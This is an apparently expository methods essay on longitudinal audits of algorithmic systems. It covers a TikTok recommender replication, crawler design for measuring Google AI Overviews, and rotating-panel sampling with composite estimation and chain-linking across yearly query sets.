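The replication took about nine person-months over five months. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but parts were missing, including the description of the database. A link to the code for a second study, by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), was broken. The papers also left out details such as how long an account should watch each video in some scenarios, and in places the published code differed from the paper's description.

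Some of the old instructions no longer made sense. In 2021, test accounts had looked for videos about that summer's European soccer championship, so Mosnar and colleagues had to choose newer interests. TikTok had also changed. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a live stream, and the program had to handle both. The page's underlying code differed between countries and changed several times during the study.

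TikTok banned five of the accounts toward the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers dropped the country from the study. They suspect that their proxy servers, which make a request appear to come from another place, triggered the bans. Some of these servers were not in the country the provider had promised, which is also a problem for an experiment about location.

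The researchers found the most serious fault only after the study, when they used European data protection law to request TikTok's own records of their accounts. The records of watched videos matched the program's almost exactly, but most accounts had no record of their likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only on the website, but likes and follows made in the mobile app did appear. The program had clicked the buttons, but the recommender may never have received the likes and follows. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a later audit, uses the mobile app instead.

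### Had TikTok changed, or the audit?

Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching videos for longer mattered only slightly more than liking them. In 2025, watching for longer had the most influence and following came second. Liking had an effect only if the account consistently liked videos on the same subjects.

This looks like a change in the recommender, but given the missing records, it may instead be a change in the website, which both teams used. If the website stopped passing on follows after 2021, following would seem to lose its influence even if the recommender still gave it the same weight.

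The new ranking is also uncertain. When accounts watched some videos for longer, their feeds became less similar to the control's over time, but only by 1 to 2 percentage points. When accounts followed creators, their feeds became more similar to the control's. Following still ranked second because the videos within those accounts' own feeds became less alike, which the researchers also took as a sign of personalization. Each scenario had only one or two pairs of accounts, so chance could have produced differences of this size.

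The method had changed too. Boeker and Urman ran about 20 sessions per scenario, usually with around 90 videos each, while Mosnar and colleagues ran four sessions of 250. Mosnar and colleagues also corrected what they considered a mistake in the earlier work, where some accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for a shorter time than the rest. They present the stronger effect of very long watching as a new finding, but Boeker and Urman had already concluded that the effect grows with watching time.

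The choice of metric could change a conclusion even when the videos were the same. Mosnar and colleagues compared videos by their hashtags in two ways. The strict measure is the Jaccard similarity of the two videos' hashtags. The lenient measure counts two videos as fully similar if they share one hashtag, or if a hashtag of one contains a hashtag of the other, as "cutecat" contains "cat". (So does "education".)

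On the strict measure, the feeds of accounts in the US were 25% to 38% similar, and most comparisons involving an account abroad gave about a tenth of that. On the lenient measure, similarity was 80% to 90% within the US and about 65% for most comparisons involving an account abroad. Taken alone, the strict results would suggest that location changes almost everything in the feed, while the lenient results suggest that most of the subjects stay the same.

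A comparison between the two studies has a similar problem, because they measured the similarity between identical accounts differently. The 2021 figure, 35%, is the share of videos that appeared in both feeds. The 2025 figure, 10%, is the average hashtag similarity between every video in one feed and every video in the other. If two accounts see the same 250 videos and no two different videos share a hashtag, the overlap in videos is 100%, but the average hashtag similarity is 0.4%, because only 250 of the 62,500 pairs match. Mosnar and colleagues describe the difference as a fall from 35% to 10% and suggest that TikTok's recommendations had become more diverse, but these figures don't show any change at TikTok.

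Running a few pairs of accounts with the 2021 watching times and session lengths alongside the new design would have shown how much the change in method affected the results. Separating the effects of a new recommender from those of new videos is harder, and would require at least the list of videos that TikTok recommended in 2021. Mosnar and colleagues criticize earlier audits for not publishing such lists. Boeker and Urman had warned that their findings might not stay accurate for long. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, still names poor reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of current audits.

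### Keeping the capture path the same

A crawler for AI Overviews doesn't need accounts with a history, but it can break in the same ways. The capture path is everything between the query and the saved record: the interface or API, location, device, language, account state, any data provider, and the parser that extracts the answer from the page. If any of these changes between waves, the results can change even though the product has not.

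Switching from an API to the public website is a particularly large change. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. If a researcher had used the API in the first wave and the website in the second, the chatbots would have seemed to get worse even if they hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues could not fully reproduce the website's results by adjusting the API's settings, so researchers are unlikely to be able to correct for the switch afterward.

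A chatbot's website and its API also cite different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) requested product recommendations on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, and sent each question to the matching API less than a third of a second after the website's answer arrived. On average, the website and the API shared 12% of their cited domains for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Repeated requests on the same website shared 26% and 30%, so chance explains much of the difference but not all of it. ChatGPT doesn't show signed-out visitors which model they are using, so its website and API may also have used different models.

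Kirgis and colleagues concede that studying chatbots through their websites is difficult and costly, but point out that users do not encounter the API. A study of the public's experience should therefore use the website or app, and the same one in every wave.

A crawl needs to check that its results are for the intended location, as well as set that location. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found that proxy servers did not reliably produce Google results for the intended place. They set the browser's geographic coordinates instead and sent 528 questions about pregnancy and baby care from five American cities. Overviews appeared for 91% to 93% of the questions in every city, so the choice of city made no noticeable difference. The choice of country can matter, since some countries had hardly any Overviews in the worldwide searches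 from 2025.

The simplest path to repeat is a signed-out browser with no history, using one device type, location and interface language. Xu and colleagues started every search this way from a data center in Virginia. Such a browser can't show what signed-in users or people on phones see. If those users matter, the researcher should add a second path and report it separately, because switching halfway would break the series. If a change is unavoidable, for example because a data provider closes, the researcher should run the old and new paths together for one wave, as with a change of sampling frame.

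### Recording what users can see

The crawler should recognize an AI Overview by the visible words "AI Overview" next to the icon, as Xu and colleagues did. These words vary with the interface language, and Google could change them, so someone should compare a sample of screenshots with the parser's results in every wave. The sample should include pages where the parser found nothing, since a redesign is most likely to cause errors there.

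Searching a page's code for the phrase "AI Overview" is not enough to establish that the page showed one. Xu and colleagues found seven pages with the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in a part users could not see. A program that searched only for the phrase would have counted all seven as having Overviews.

Hu and colleagues found that Google sometimes sends a complete Overview to the browser and then hides it. In April 2025, they ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care and found a visible Overview for 1,272 of them, or 84%. Another 157 pages had a hidden Overview in their code. Counting these too would have raised the rate to 95%.

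About 16% of the hidden answers had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible Overviews, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google seems to have filtered out some poor answers after generating them.

A crawler should therefore record separately whether Google generated an Overview and whether it displayed one. If Google had stopped hiding answers a month later, the visible rate could have risen from 84% to 95% without any change in how many Overviews Google generated. People would have been seeing more AI answers, and researchers could tell from the record of hidden answers that the increase came from weaker filtering.

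### Failed requests and retries

Sometimes Google returns a captcha, the page doesn't finish loading, or the parser can't read it. None of these outcomes shows whether an ordinary user would have seen an Overview.

| What the crawler received | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A complete page with a visible Overview | AI answer |
| A complete page with a hidden Overview | No visible AI answer, with a separate note |
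| A complete page without an Overview | No AI answer |
| A captcha, an error or an incomplete page | Missing |
| A complete page that the parser can't read | Missing until someone has checked the screenshot |

Suppose Overviews appear for 40% of searches in both of two waves, and a researcher sends 1,000 searches in each. In the first wave 50 requests fail, and in the second 200 do. If the researcher counts failures as "no AI answer", the measured rate falls from 38% to 32%, but if the researcher leaves them out, it stays at 40%.

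Leaving out failed searches is safe only if failure is unrelated to whether an Overview appears. Pages with long AI answers might load more slowly and fail more often. The researcher should therefore also report the range of possible rates. In the second wave, 320 of the 800 successful searches brought up an Overview. If none of the 200 failed searches would have brought one up, the rate is 32%, and if all of them would have, it is 52%. A range this wide is a good reason to repair the crawler before drawing conclusions about a trend.

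Published figures don't always distinguish an answer that didn't appear from one the crawl failed to record. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recovered an Overview from 134 of 351 searches, or 38%. In their methods section, they describe these as the Overviews their parser could recover, but in their limitations they treat 134 as the number that appeared. Since the parser could have missed some, 38% is a lower limit for the activation rate. They handled citations better, counting an answer with no sources as zero and an answer whose sources they could not read as missing.

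Trying again after a failed request is sensible, as long as the crawler doesn't also try again when a complete page has no Overview. Oumi's program did both, as Webb describes, which is why its quiz could not measure the activation rate. If an Overview appears on a share p of requests, independently each time, the chance of seeing at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance on one request | At least once in two attempts | At least once in four attempts |
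|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 96% | 99.8% |

With four attempts, a feature that users see half the time appears to be present almost always. The retries also distort changes over time. A rise from 50% to 80% shrinks to about 6 points, while a rise from 5% to 20% grows to about 40 points.

These figures assume that every query is equally likely to trigger an Overview. If half the queries always triggered one and the other half never did, retrying would leave the average at 50%. The number of attempts alone is therefore not enough to correct a published rate.

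The crawler should retry a search only until it receives a complete page, and use that page. It should log the time of every attempt and the reason for any failure. It should stop retrying when the wave ends, so that a page collected on Thursday isn't counted in Monday's results. When Xu and colleagues' crawler met a captcha, it put the search back in the queue, up to 20 times, without trying to bypass the captcha. Repeats planned to measure chance variation differ from retries because the researcher sets their number in advance and counts every result.

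### Saving the cited pages immediately

To check whether an Overview's sources support it, researchers need the sources as they were when Google generated the Overview. Xu and colleagues' crawler often saved the cited pages hours or days later. The saved pages supported 89% of the Overviews' claims across all topics, but only 48% in the Climate category.

Most of the searches in that category were about the weather. An Overview might correctly give the morning's temperature and cite a forecast page that showed a different temperature by the time the crawler saved it. The researchers' grading program would then mark the claim as unsupported or false. School closings caused a similar problem in the Jobs and Education category, where the rate rose from 77% to 88% after the researchers excluded 12 Overviews about such fast-changing information.

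A crawler should save each cited page right after saving the Overview, and record both times. This may not fully solve the weather problem, because Xu and colleagues believe Google took the figures from a separate data feed rather than the text of the cited pages. For such queries, reporting the support rate separately is better than treating every mismatch as Google's error.

The delay also has to stay about the same from wave to wave. If a faster crawler saved the pages within a minute in the second year, the support rate would rise even if the Overviews were no better.

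Researchers also have to decide which citations to save. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that Overviews cited an average of 5.8 pages in the text and 7.2 in the source panel beside it. A study that used the text in one wave and the panel in the next would report an increase in sources even if the Overviews hadn't changed. Saving and labeling both lists avoids this.

### What to archive

Hu and colleagues saved each results page in full and extracted the Overviews afterwards. This lets researchers correct parsing mistakes by applying a better parser to every earlier wave, which they couldn't do if they had kept only the extracted text.

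| What to keep | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| The exact queries, their order and the rule for choosing them | Send the same queries, or draw new ones in the same way |
| The settings for location, device, language and account, and the software versions | Rebuild the capture path |
| A log of every attempt, including failures | Recalculate rates with a different rule for missing data |
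| The full code of each results page and a screenshot | Correct the parser and check what users could see |
| The cited pages, with the time of each capture | Check the claims again |
| The grading instructions, the grading model's exact version and any human grades | Reproduce the scores or apply a new standard |

A screenshot shows what was visible but usually leaves out the links' addresses, while the page's code includes the links and any hidden answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also saved the network traffic from the chatbots' websites, which contained the full addresses of Gemini's citations.

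For audits that use accounts, the archive should include the actions the program attempted and, if the researchers can get it, the company's record of them. In the TikTok study, comparing the two revealed the missing likes and follows. The comparison would have been more useful after a short trial, before the researchers had spent months on the main experiment.

A full archive is not always legal or affordable. Wang and colleagues warn that the terms of service of chatbot companies may prohibit automated use of their websites, even for research. Boeker and Urman wrote that TikTok's terms prohibited scraping only when it was for commercial purposes. Mosnar and colleagues had accounts banned. They considered the accounts a potential violation, but argued that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, permits such research when it concerns systemic risks.

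According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which brings obligations on independent audits and researchers' access to data. Researchers elsewhere may have no comparable right, so they should get legal advice before starting a series they hope to continue for years.

A team can send only a limited number of queries through a website. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 every three hours, partly to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, one pass through all 28,659 questions in the six general tests they started from would have taken about 24 days. They instead used a selection of 858 questions, which takes less than a day. A smaller set is more useful for measuring change if the team can repeat it and could send the larger one only once.

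Privacy can prevent researchers from sharing their queries. Some of the 528 questions that Hu and colleagues sent from five cities came from the browsing records of American volunteers. The researchers could not make these records anonymous, so they published only the overall results. Their main experiment started from a public collection of Bing searches, so others can repeat it exactly, but the collection leaves out rare queries to protect the people who typed them.

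## Combining a fixed core with fresh queries

A researcher can also repeat some of the queries in each wave and draw the rest anew. Survey statisticians call this a rotating panel. They developed it for surveys of people and farmland. In those surveys, repeating a sample measures change more precisely, but an old sample gradually stops resembling the population.

### Eight groups of households

The US Current Population Survey, which produces the country's monthly unemployment rate, has rotated its sample in the same way since July 1953. It divides about 60,000 homes into eight groups, each representative of the whole country. Interviewers question a group for four months in a row, stop for eight, and return for four more, according to the handbook entry *Current Population Survey* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

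A group that joins in January 2026 therefore takes part from January to April 2026 and again from January to April 2027. In any month, 75% of the sample is the same as in the month before, and 50% is the same as a year earlier. Canada instead replaces a sixth of its sample every month and Australia an eighth, as Mehran and Fallah Mohsenkhani (2011) report in *Optimal weighting and overlap for composite estimation in repeated surveys*.

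The rotation also helps after every census, when the whole sample needs replacing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey* explains that homes from the new sample would join one group at a time between April 2025 and July 2026. During those months, the old and new samples run side by side.

People change their answers when they are interviewed repeatedly. A draft handbook chapter from the UN Statistics Division reports that unemployment among Americans in their first interview is consistently about 7% higher than the average over all eight interviews. One suggested reason is that people learn which answers lead to more questions. Search queries don't change with repetition, but a company can adjust its system to queries it knows about, as Microsoft did after NPR shared some with it. In a rotating panel, a researcher can look for such effects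 by comparing results for long-used queries with results for newer ones of the same type in the same wave.

### What overlap does to the error

Suppose that two waves have n queries each, and that a share P of the queries appears in both. Let S² be the variance of the outcome between queries, and let ρ be the correlation between a repeated query's results in the two waves. Each wave's average has a variance of S²/n. The repeated queries give the two averages a covariance of PρS²/n, so the variance of the change is

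S²/n + S²/n − 2PρS²/n = (2S²/n)(1 − Pρ)

and the variance of the average over both waves is

(S²/2n)(1 + Pρ)

For an activation rate of 30%, S² is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. With 1,000 queries per wave and a ρ of 0.8, the standard errors are:

| Queries repeated | Error of the change | Error of the two-wave average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Half | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| All | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

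If a sample happens to include too many queries that bring up Overviews, repeating it makes both averages too high. The excess mostly disappears when the researcher subtracts one average from the other, but it remains when the researcher combines them. Overlap therefore makes trends more precise and levels less precise. (These errors leave out shifts that affect all queries on the same day.)

When half the queries are repeated, giving the repeated ones more weight estimates the change more precisely than subtracting one overall average from the other. Subtracting the averages gives an error of 1.6 points. The 500 repeated queries alone give an error of 1.3 points, and the other queries alone give 2.9 points. Weighting the estimate from the repeated queries five times as heavily as the estimate from the others reduces the error to 1.2 points.

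Statisticians call this a composite estimate, and the Current Population Survey also uses one. Mehran and Fallah Mohsenkhani describe an overlap of one half as optimal for estimating change this way. A composite estimate improves most on simple subtraction at that overlap, but repeating every query still gives the smallest error.

Kolenikov and Angeles (2005), in *On reuse of clusters in repeated studies*, add costs to this calculation. If observing the same unit twice costs no more than observing two different units once each, repeating the whole sample is the most precise way to measure change. Repeating a search costs about as much as running a new one, so adding fresh queries doesn't make the measurement of change more precise. Researchers still need fresh queries because an old list can't show what people search for now.

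### How similar are repeated results?

The benefit of overlap depends on ρ. The UN Statistics Division suggests values of about 0.8 for interviews with the same households and about 0.3 for different households in the same neighborhoods. Replacing a query with another on the same subject may also keep part of the benefit.

For AI Overviews, the trending searches allow a rough estimate. Let p be the activation rate, and assume that it is the same on both dates. A query then has an Overview on exactly one of the two dates with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If a is the share of pairs that agree, then

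ρ = 1 − (1 − a) / (2p(1 − p))

Xu and colleagues found 95.9% agreement and an overall activation rate of 13.7%. This gives 1 − 0.041/0.236, or about 0.83.

The calculation also assumes that recurring queries had the same activation rate as the whole sample, which is doubtful. Recurring queries probably brought up an Overview only about 9% of the time, as calculated earlier, and at that rate ρ falls to 0.75.

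The correlation is probably even lower over a year, since those pairs were at most 39 days apart. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (2024) cites experiments on search software in which results for individual queries varied more as the time between measurements grew.

In Aral and colleagues' fixed list, about 37% of searches in the seven original countries had an Overview in 2024 and 60% in 2025. With those rates, the correlation between the two years could not have been higher than about 0.63, even if no search lost its Overview. With a correlation of 0.5, repeating all 1,000 queries gives an error of 1.4 points instead of 0.9, which is still better than the 2.0 points from two separate samples.

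These values apply only to activation. The correlation is probably lower for whether an Overview cites a particular website, because the sources change so much from one answer to the next.

### Shared queries in the LongEval lab

LongEval, a yearly research competition, tests how well search programs handle changing data. For its first edition, the organizers collected web pages and real queries from Qwant, a French search engine, in June, July and September 2022. The three monthly query lists contain 753, 860 and 910 queries, and 124 queries appear in all three, according to *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures* (2023).

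*Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) used those 124 queries to compare six search programs over time. One was BM25, an old formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query. Its score for how high it ranked the relevant pages, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.269 in June to 0.306 in September.

Neither BM25 nor the queries had changed between June and September, so the rise must have come from the web pages or from the relevance ratings, which the organizers derived from users' clicks. If a company had run BM25 behind a closed website, outsiders could easily have attributed the rise to an upgrade.

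Keller and colleagues therefore used BM25 as a reference for the other programs. A newer program called monoT5 also improved, from 0.295 to 0.311, but its lead over BM25 shrank from about 10% to less than 2%. (None of the changes over time was statistically significant. But Keller and colleagues used unpaired tests, which ignore that the queries were the same and can therefore miss real changes.)

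A researcher monitoring AI answers could use a reference in the same way, by having an unchanged open-weight model answer each wave's questions from the ordinary search results. If both this model and Google did worse on new questions, the questions had probably become harder. This comparison would help explain changes in accuracy but not in activation, because the model has no rule for when to answer.

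LongEval also shows why every query needs a permanent identifier. The organizers' plan for the following year, *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025), reports that the queries in earlier editions overlapped heavily but that the released identifiers made the overlap hard to find. For the 2025 edition, the organizers merged similar queries and unified the identifiers. Cancellieri and colleagues note in their overview of the results that the new data therefore can't be compared directly with the old.

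### A one-year monitor of AI Overviews

The following design measures both the change in activation rate for the same queries and the current activation rate in one country. Its sampling frame is a keyword database with search volumes that the vendor updates every month. The researcher saves each version and divides the queries into eight strata by combining two query types (questions and other searches) with four topics (health, news and politics, shopping, and everything else).

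The 13 main waves are four weeks apart. Each includes a core of 800 queries that stays the same all year and 800 fresh queries from the latest version of the database. For each half, the researcher draws 100 queries per stratum, giving queries with more searches a proportionally higher chance of being selected. If a fresh draw includes a core query, the researcher should keep that query, because excluding it would make the fresh sample less typical of current searches.

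| Part | Queries | When | Requests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 800 | All 13 waves | 20,800 |
| Fresh queries | 800 new ones each time | All 13 waves | 20,800 |
| Weekly subset of the core | 200 | The 39 weeks between waves | 15,600 |
| Private reserve | 200 | Waves 1, 7 and 13 | 1,200 |
| Recruits for next year's core | 400 | Waves 12 and 13 | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 60,000 |

The crawler sends every query twice on the same day to measure the noise floor. It spreads each wave over five weekdays and mixes core and fresh queries in random order. Each core query runs on the same weekday and at the same hour throughout the year.

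The weekly subset helps date a change. With a ρ of 0.8 and a rate of 30%, 200 queries measure a change with a standard error of about 2 points, so a jump of 6 points would usually stand out within a week. The main waves would then show which strata the change affected.

The private reserve is a second random sample from the same frame as the core. The researcher publishes the core so that others can repeat the study, but doesn't publish the reserve or share it with Google. If results change on the core but not on the reserve, Google may have reacted to the published queries, though gaps below about 5 points could be due to chance. Google still sees the reserve queries when the crawler sends them, so the crawler sends them in only three waves.

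The researcher should write the rules for removing queries before the first wave:

1. A core query leaves during the year only if the crawler can no longer send it or, in a test of accuracy, if nobody can determine the right answer anymore.
2. The person who decides this doesn't see the query's results.
3. A query stays even if people stop searching for it, because the core represents usage in the first wave.
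4. At the end of the year, half of the core leaves by lot.
5. The replacements come at random from the fresh queries in the same strata, whether or not they brought up an Overview.

The replacements come from the fresh queries in wave 11, and the crawler sends them again in waves 12 and 13. The outgoing queries stay through wave 13, so the old and new cores run together for three waves. This overlap reduces the influence of a single odd week on the comparison between them.

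### Separating changed results from changed usage

To combine the strata, the researcher weights each one by its share of all searches. The core keeps the weights from the first wave all year, while each fresh sample gets the current weights. In the first wave, the core and fresh halves should have about the same activation rate. If they don't, the sampling or the weights probably contain a mistake.

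In later waves, the change in the core estimates how much results have changed for the original mix of searches. The gap between the fresh queries and the core in the same wave estimates the composition effect. This follows from the formula for splitting an average:

Σ [w_2(q) − w_1(q)] · p_2(q) = Σ w_2(q) · p_2(q) − Σ w_1(q) · p_2(q)

The fresh queries estimate the first sum on the right, and the core estimates the second.

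In the earlier example with questions and keyword searches, the core would show the 4-point rise from changed results, and the fresh queries would be another 12 points higher. With 800 queries in each half, the standard errors would be about 1 point for the rise and 2 points for the gap between the halves. Both halves run on the same days, so a shift that affects all queries on a given day would cancel out of the gap, but it could still distort the rise.

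Comparing the core with the fresh sample within each stratum shows where the gap comes from. If the activation rate for questions is the same in both samples, and the rate for other searches is too, the gap is due to people asking questions in a larger share of their searches. If fresh questions trigger Overviews more often than core questions, the questions themselves have also changed, perhaps by getting longer.

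Results for both the core and the fresh queries should come from single waves, because a core query has 13 chances during the year to bring up an Overview or a citation of a certain website, and a fresh query has only one. In a panel of AI Overviews that Mehri and colleagues describe, 72% of the combinations of query and website appeared in at least one of 11 to 13 waves, but an average of only 19% appeared in a single wave.

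### Linking one year's core to the next

The core can be updated by chain-linking, the method statisticians use for consumer price indices. They track the cost of a fixed basket of goods and services, but have to update the basket as people buy different things. In the period when they switch, they price both baskets. They calculate the ratio of new to old prices from the old basket up to the switch and from the new basket after it, then multiply the two ratios.

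For an activation rate, the researcher can add percentage points instead of multiplying. If A is the old core and B is the new one, the change over two years is

(A_1 − A_0) + (B_2 − B_1)

where 0 is the start, 1 is the period when both cores run, and 2 is the end.

| | Start of year 1 | Both cores running | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old core | 30% | 36% | |
| New core | | 42% | 45% |

Joining the two series directly would give a rise from 30% to 45%, or 15 points. The chain-linked rise is 6 + 3, or 9 points. The other 6 points are the difference between the two cores in the same period, so they come from the change of queries.

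The linked series shows how results changed for queries that were current at the start of each year. A researcher can use the fresh queries, but not the linked series, to estimate the share of searches that now bring up an Overview.

Every link adds error. With 800 core queries and a ρ of 0.5 over a year, the error in one year's change is about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, they combine to 1.6 × √4, or 3.2 points, after four years. Keeping half the queries at each switch reduces this, because the errors from those queries partly cancel in the period when both cores run. If both cores run on the same days, the effects of unusual days in that period also cancel, since A_1 and B_1 have opposite signs in the formula.

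Systematic errors grow faster. Suppose the researcher chose new core queries because they had brought up an Overview. The new core's rate would fall through regression to the mean. If this lowered the measured rate by 3 points a year, the linked series would show a 12-point decline after four years even though Google had changed nothing. Price indices have a related problem called chain drift, where an index with too many links can fail to return to its starting value even when every price does.

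Linking once a year should therefore be enough. The private reserve stays the same from year to year and needs no links, so it can be used to check the linked series. If the two differ by much more than their errors would explain, something has probably gone wrong with the replacements.

### Costs and the problem of aging

The monitor needs 60,000 requests a year, slightly more than the 55,393 searches that Xu and colleagues ran in 40 days. A bigger drawback is that each half is less precise than a full sample would be. Repeating all 1,600 queries would reduce the error in the estimated change from 1.0 to 0.7 points at a ρ of 0.8. Using 1,600 new queries each time would reduce the error in the estimated current rate from 1.6 to 1.1 points.

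Measuring accuracy can cost much more with fresh queries than with repeated ones, because someone has to research the correct answer to each new question. Suppose running and grading a search costs $1 and researching an answer costs $10. Asking one question in two waves costs $12, and asking a different question in each wave costs $22. A team with a small budget could keep most of its questions and add only a small fresh sample.

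The design is also more complicated to run and explain. The researcher has to maintain two sets of weights, and readers may not understand why there are two activation rates. A chart with separate lines for the core and the fresh queries would help, as long as each line is labeled with what it measures.

The core still ages during the year. Suppose it includes a search about a rocket launch from the week of the first wave. Without changing its rule, Google may withhold an Overview while the news is breaking and show one a month later. The core's activation rate would rise, and the gap between core and fresh queries would also be misleading, because the fresh sample always includes searches about the latest news.

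The 400 recruits help measure this effect because the crawler sends them when they are new and again four and eight weeks later. If their activation rate rises relative to the old core, queries probably become more likely to trigger an Overview as they age. Putting searches about current events in a separate stratum would keep this effect from distorting the results for other subjects.

### When to repeat everything or nothing

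Repeating every query is usually best for a single before-and-after comparison, such as a test around an announced model upgrade. The UN Statistics Division likewise recommends keeping the whole sample when a survey runs only twice, and replacing half of it each time when the survey runs three or more times. A fixed set is also enough when using an API to detect unannounced changes to a model, because this doesn't require knowing what users ask.

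Someone who only wants the current activation rate should draw every query anew. The same applies to a yearly average, because repeated queries add less information about it than new ones. Tests on breaking news and new false claims also need mostly fresh questions, since a claim can become much easier to check within weeks. A few repeated claims still help show whether one month's questions were harder than another's.

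When a team can run only a few queries, splitting the sample can make both estimates too imprecise. With 100 queries per wave, repeating all of them gives an error of 2.9 points for the change when ρ is 0.8. With 50 core and 50 fresh queries, that error rises to 4.1 points, and the error of the composition effect is about 9 points. The team would do better to decide which of the two questions matters more and use all 100 queries for it.
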